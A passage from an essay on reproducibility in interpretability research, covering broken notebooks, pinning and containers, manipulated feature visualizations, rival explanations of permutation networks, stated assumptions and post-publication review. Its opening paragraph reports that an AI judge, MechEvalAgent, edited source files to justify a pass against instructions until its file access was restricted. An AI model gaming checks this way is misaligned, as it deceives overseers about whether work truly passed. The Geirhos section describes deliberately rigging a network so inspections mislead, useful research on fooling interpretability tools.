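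The judges took 2.2 hours per project on average: 1.0 for the AI replications, 2.3 for the open-ended projects and 3.35 for the human-written repositories. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for an AI-written project and about an hour for a human-written one. In early runs, however, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, so the researchers had to restrict its access to files.

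All three judges co-wrote the paper, and only one judge examined each project, so we don't know how often two judges would have agreed. The sample also doesn't represent the published field, because two thirds of it came from AI agents and seven of the ten human-written repositories belong to papers co-authored by David Bau.

A much larger sample has to come from another field. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2024), Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen collected 27,271 notebooks linked to 3,467 biomedical papers. Of the 22,578 written in Python, 15,817 had a standard file listing the packages they needed, and an automatic program installed those packages for 10,388. Only 1,203 of these ran to the end without an error. The results matched the saved originals in 879, which is 8.5% of the notebooks whose packages could be installed and less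 than three quarters of those that finished.

These percentages are not comparable with Bai and colleagues'. Samuel and Mietchen's program did not repair anything, whereas a person might have fixed some notebooks in a minute by correcting a file path. Their study measures how often a notebook runs without help, which is what Google offered readers in 2018.

### Which remedies prevent which failures?

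Pinning, or specifying the exact version of each package, protects a notebook from changes like the one in TransformerLens. A notebook that installs a particular 2.x release will keep the old defaults. Pinning TensorFlow would not have kept the Distill notebooks running, because Colab also chooses the Python version, and its current versions cannot run TensorFlow 1.

Authors can deal with that by saving a container, a file that holds Python and the system software along with the packages. Google began publishing lists of Colab's installed packages in September 2022 and released a container image of the whole environment in June 2023. Both came too late for TensorFlow 1, but an author can now keep the image on which a notebook last worked. Readers have to run the image on their own machine or a rented one, which takes more effort than opening a browser.

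Saved outputs are useful even when the code no longer runs. The stored copy of Lucid's tutorial shows that unit 476 of layer mixed4a reached a score of 1,150.8 with the default settings, and that the joint objective for units 476 and 465 reached 2,312.0. Someone testing a port can compare its scores with these, allowing for the random starting image. Comparing new results with saved outputs would also reveal a silent change from 5 to 2.

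Even with pinned software, a notebook can fail if its data disappears. *Activation Grids* downloads its photograph of a dog and a cat from a Google storage address, and if Google deleted the file, the notebook would fail even in a perfect copy of the 2018 environment. Keeping copies of data and model weights in a long-term archive prevents this. A script that cannot load the right model should stop with an error instead of substituting another.

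Automatic tests can catch faults before readers do. TransformerLens 3.0 adds tests that compare the outputs of each supported type of model with those of the Hugging Face version. These can detect a loading error that changes the model's predictions. A test that compared only predictions would miss the effect of centring, which leaves them unchanged. To check that a published claim about a head's contribution still holds, authors would need a test that recalculates the contribution and compares it with a stored value. Running the whole notebook regularly on a clean machine would also reveal unreadable files and missing packages.

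Automatic tests only cover uploaded code. A simpler remedy for missing scripts, like those missing from the concept-erasing repository, is a list that matches every figure and table in the paper to the command that produces it.

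## Does a successful rerun show that the claim is true?

If a reader runs every command in a repository and gets every number in the paper, they know that the code produces the reported result. But the result may not support the authors' explanation, and the explanation may not hold for other inputs or networks. Checking either usually requires evidence that the original code didn't collect.

### Doubts in the original articles

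Near its end, the Distill article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* asks whether a neuron means roughly the same thing in different images, and whether its feature visualization shows that meaning accurately. A semantic dictionary depends on both answers being yes, because it shows the same picture for a channel whatever photograph the reader loads. Checks by the same researchers, using photographs and diverse optimised images, had suggested a clear meaning for many of GoogLeNet's neurons, but other neurons responded to a mixture of things, such as cats and cars. For a neuron like that, a notebook could show a picture of a cat beside a photograph of a car, and every rerun would give the same result.

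They also had doubts about attribution. Their basic rule, activation times gradient, works well if the output is a nearly linear function of the neurons. They thought this was a safe assumption for neighbouring layers, but neurons can interact over longer distances. Suppose an output stays at zero until the sum of two neurons passes 1, and then equals the excess. With both neurons at 1, the output is 1, but the rule assigns 1 to each neuron, or 2 in total. Raising the neurons from zero one at a time gives the right total, but whichever neuron goes second gets all the credit, which is called path-dependence. They believed from experience that this was not a dominating problem for high-level features, but they gave no measurements.

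### Feature visualizations that mislead

Five years later, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether feature visualizations can be trusted. They began by sabotaging InceptionV1, the network in the Distill notebooks. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts, and trained a classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that appear during feature visualization. They then built a new unit that in effect computes

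A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For a photograph, E is 1, the first term vanishes and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0 and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a donut. When the researchers altered the whole final layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly identical pictures without changing the accuracy at all. Anyone who reran the visualization code on these networks would get the misleading pictures again.

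Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1 that nobody had manipulated. They fed the network its own visualization of each class and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs of the class. On their scale, a score of 1 means the activations are as similar as those for two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they are as similar as those for photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and higher in the last third. In many layers, the activations for a cat photograph were no closer to those for the "cat" visualization than to those for a pizza photograph. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

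That conclusion is probably too broad for the Distill figures. The test used only class units in the last layer, because researchers know what those should respond to. Most of the Distill images target channels in hidden layers. A visualization might also show the right feature but repeat it at odd sizes and in odd colours, which would change the activations in the early layers. This explanation is less convincing for the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects.

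Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and someone knows only which images produce the highest and lowest values. They can guess 0.5 for every new image and never be off by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting those two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. This is a worst-case result, so visualizations might still be informative about most real neurons, and researchers who also look at photographs have more information. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm hypotheses about it.

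*Feature Accentuation* (2024) offers a partial reply. Its method starts from a photograph instead of random noise and penalises changes to the activations in a hidden layer. On the test from Geirhos and colleagues, ordinary visualizations again did badly, but the new images resembled photographs of the class even more than those photographs resembled each other. The penalty explains some of that success, since it keeps activations close to those of a real photograph. The researchers also asked people to pick which of two images would strongly activate a feature. Participants were right 58.4% of the time after seeing the new images, 55.9% after seeing the photographs that activate the feature most, and 50.3%, about chance, with no explanation. The new images can also mislead. Accentuating "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana changed the picture substantially, although the network had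 found nothing like a school bus in the original. The researchers suggest hiding such changes with an attribution map, but that raises the other doubt from 2018 again.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes an image until the distribution of its activations in several layers matches that of real photographs, instead of maximising activations. The proof about highest and lowest values doesn't apply directly to this method, but the resulting image depends partly on which photographs the researcher chose as references.

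### Two explanations of the same network

People can disagree about a feature visualization because they have to interpret a picture. But researchers have also disagreed about tiny networks whose task has an exact mathematical description. In one such task, the network receives two permutations (reorderings) of five objects and has to output the single permutation equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 permutations, so only 14,400 inputs are possible. Two peer-reviewed papers studied networks with one hidden layer that perform this task, and explained them differently.

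Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each permutation x so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the combined permutation. In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them in its hidden layer. It then gives each possible answer c a score equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

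The same method works for adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where the matrix for each hour is a rotation by 30 degrees times the hour. The score for answer c is 2cos(30° × (a + b − c)). For 3 + 4, this gives 2 for 7 o'clock, 1.73 for 6 and 8, and −2 for 1 o'clock.

The evidence for this explanation was good. In the main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues removed ρ(ab) for the more important representation from the hidden layer, the network's loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. They also released their code and a demo notebook.

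Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort permutations into classes called cosets, such as all the permutations that move object 1 to place 3. In a simplified version of their account, one neuron helps determine whether a certain object ends up in place 5. The first permutation moves the object to some place p, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on p. The second permutation moves whatever is in place q to place 5, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on q. The two numbers cancel only if p = q, which means that the object ends up in place 5. Otherwise, either this neuron or a partner with the signs reversed becomes active and raises the scores of answers that put the object elsewhere. With neurons for all 25 combinations of object and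 place, the network can identify the right permutation. Their experiments altering the network supported this account, and they too released their code.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the two papers had described different aspects of one mechanism. In the most common representation, the matrices ρ(x) rearrange a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. A neuron's input from a permutation x depends on where ρ(x) sends one of these vectors. Permutations that send it to the same place give the same input, which produces the coset pattern. The input is also a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), the pattern Chughtai and colleagues saw. Wu and colleagues prove that weights showing both patterns must have this form.

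Their explanation also solved a puzzle in the earlier results, where networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The common one rearranges a set of five vectors, while the other needs a set of at least ten. The mechanism uses a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the common representation takes at least 25 neurons and the other takes at least 100.

Rerunning either paper's code would not have settled the dispute. The first would show representations and the second would show cosets, since Wu and colleagues found both patterns in every network they examined. The papers disagreed about how the neurons work together to produce the answer, and neither had fully worked that out. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the hidden layer multiplies matrices, and a network could have the coset pattern and still give many wrong answers. Experiments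 that altered the network did not settle the dispute either. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network that could not be working as the coset explanation describes, the results were in the same direction as the original ones.

Wu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. A good explanation should provide shortcuts that make the proof fast. Across 100 networks, the proof based on their own explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0%. Wu and colleagues warn that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because they may have translated the explanation into a program badly.

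The 50.4% average is misleading, because the guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the failures had a structure that the new explanation does not cover. All 100 networks had learned the same task from random starting weights. A notebook that always loads one saved network could confirm the explanation on every run, even though the explanation fails for many of the others. Tests on other models, like those by MechEvalAgent and in the circuit-tracing replications, are designed to catch this.

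### Do papers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should state what must be true for their results to support a causal claim. Economists call these conditions identification assumptions. In the patching example with Anna and Ben, the high score suggests that the model normally uses the information at that point, but only if the patch did not switch on a usually inactive route through the model, which could produce the same score.

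Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into features. Researchers who say that one of these features causes a behaviour often also assume that the features are the model's own basic units. Leask and colleagues tested this assumption in 2025 by training autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, so the features found depend partly on the size the researcher chose.

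Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None included a direct test that could have proved an assumption wrong. Five used a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three did so in part. The other two, which kept the score separate from the causal claim, were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

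Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Again, neither coder found a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Abstracts rarely mention section headings, so finding none in 30 papers adds little to the result from the first ten. The coders also often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it used a score in their place, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules or a lack of information in the abstracts could also explain it.

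Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, to name the strategy that supports it. The main text would list the assumptions in a numbered section. Authors would test each important assumption, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it. They accept that such sections could become boilerplate and suggest telling reviewers how to recognise it. Authors could also avoid the requirement by describing their findings without causal language, which might make papers more honest or just vaguer.

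### Conference rules, benchmarks and shared reviewing

Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, to add these requirements to its author checklist. The 2025 checklist asked whether authors provided code and data with instructions for reproducing the main results. Authors could answer "no" and explain why, because NeurIPS recognised that release is not always possible. Reviewers could not reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code was central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. The checklist also asked, in general terms, that authors discuss strong assumptions. A stricter rule on code would shut out some work on private models and make every submission more work to prepare. But under the present rule, authors can truthfully answer "yes" without anyone running the code. Checking a repository can take hours, as it did for the judges in Bai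 and colleagues' study, and reviewers rarely have that long.

Benchmarks can move some of this work away from individual papers. MIB (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers compare interpretability methods on shared tasks and models. One part of its leaderboard ranks methods for finding circuits, and the other ranks methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable. In the second part, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, which would have been hard to learn from separate papers that each used their own tests. But a method that does well on MIB's tasks can still give a wrong explanation of a different behaviour. Lin and Liu's objection also applies, because a high score for a circuit does not rule out other explanations that would score equally well.

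Second Look Research works on individual papers. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), it aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. A dedicated group is useful because researchers get little credit for repeating other people's work, but it can cover only a few papers in a fast-growing field. Readers also need to check what each replication involved. Lan and colleagues use "replication" for repeating exactly the same study, which may amount to a rerun, and "reproduction" for a study under changed conditions.

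Lan and colleagues propose that reviewing should continue after publication. Useful checks already appear in forum comments, chat servers and social media threads, where they are easy to lose. For example, one researcher applied a stricter test to a well-known GPT-2 circuit and posted the results in a LessWrong comment. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect, less than the paper's own measure had suggested. Lan and colleagues want a public platform that would keep such results, along with failed experiments and partial replications, next to the claims they concern. Users would also propose guidelines there, such as a test that every circuit paper should include, and debate them using evidence from the stored experiments.

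The platform would also track what each claim depends on, down to a particular plot or assumption. If someone showed that an assumption was false, it would mark the claims that rely on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. AI agents could help trace these connections and rerun code, with people checking their work.

Low participation is the most obvious risk. The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues say that researchers gain little from checking small parts of other people's papers. They hope that public records of reviews and contributions would help people's careers, as GitHub profiles do for programmers, but they have not tested this. They also worry that passing a checklist could make a study seem more rigorous than it is, so they want guidelines to set minimum requirements and remain open to revision. The numerical scores they suggest for claims could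 have the same effect, because a figure like 80% looks precise even if the weights behind it are guesses.

Claim tracking might have clarified the dispute over permutations sooner. An entry for the coset explanation could have listed the coset pattern, which the evidence supported, separately from the assumption that this pattern was enough to produce correct answers. Testing that assumption would still have required the work that Wu and colleagues did.
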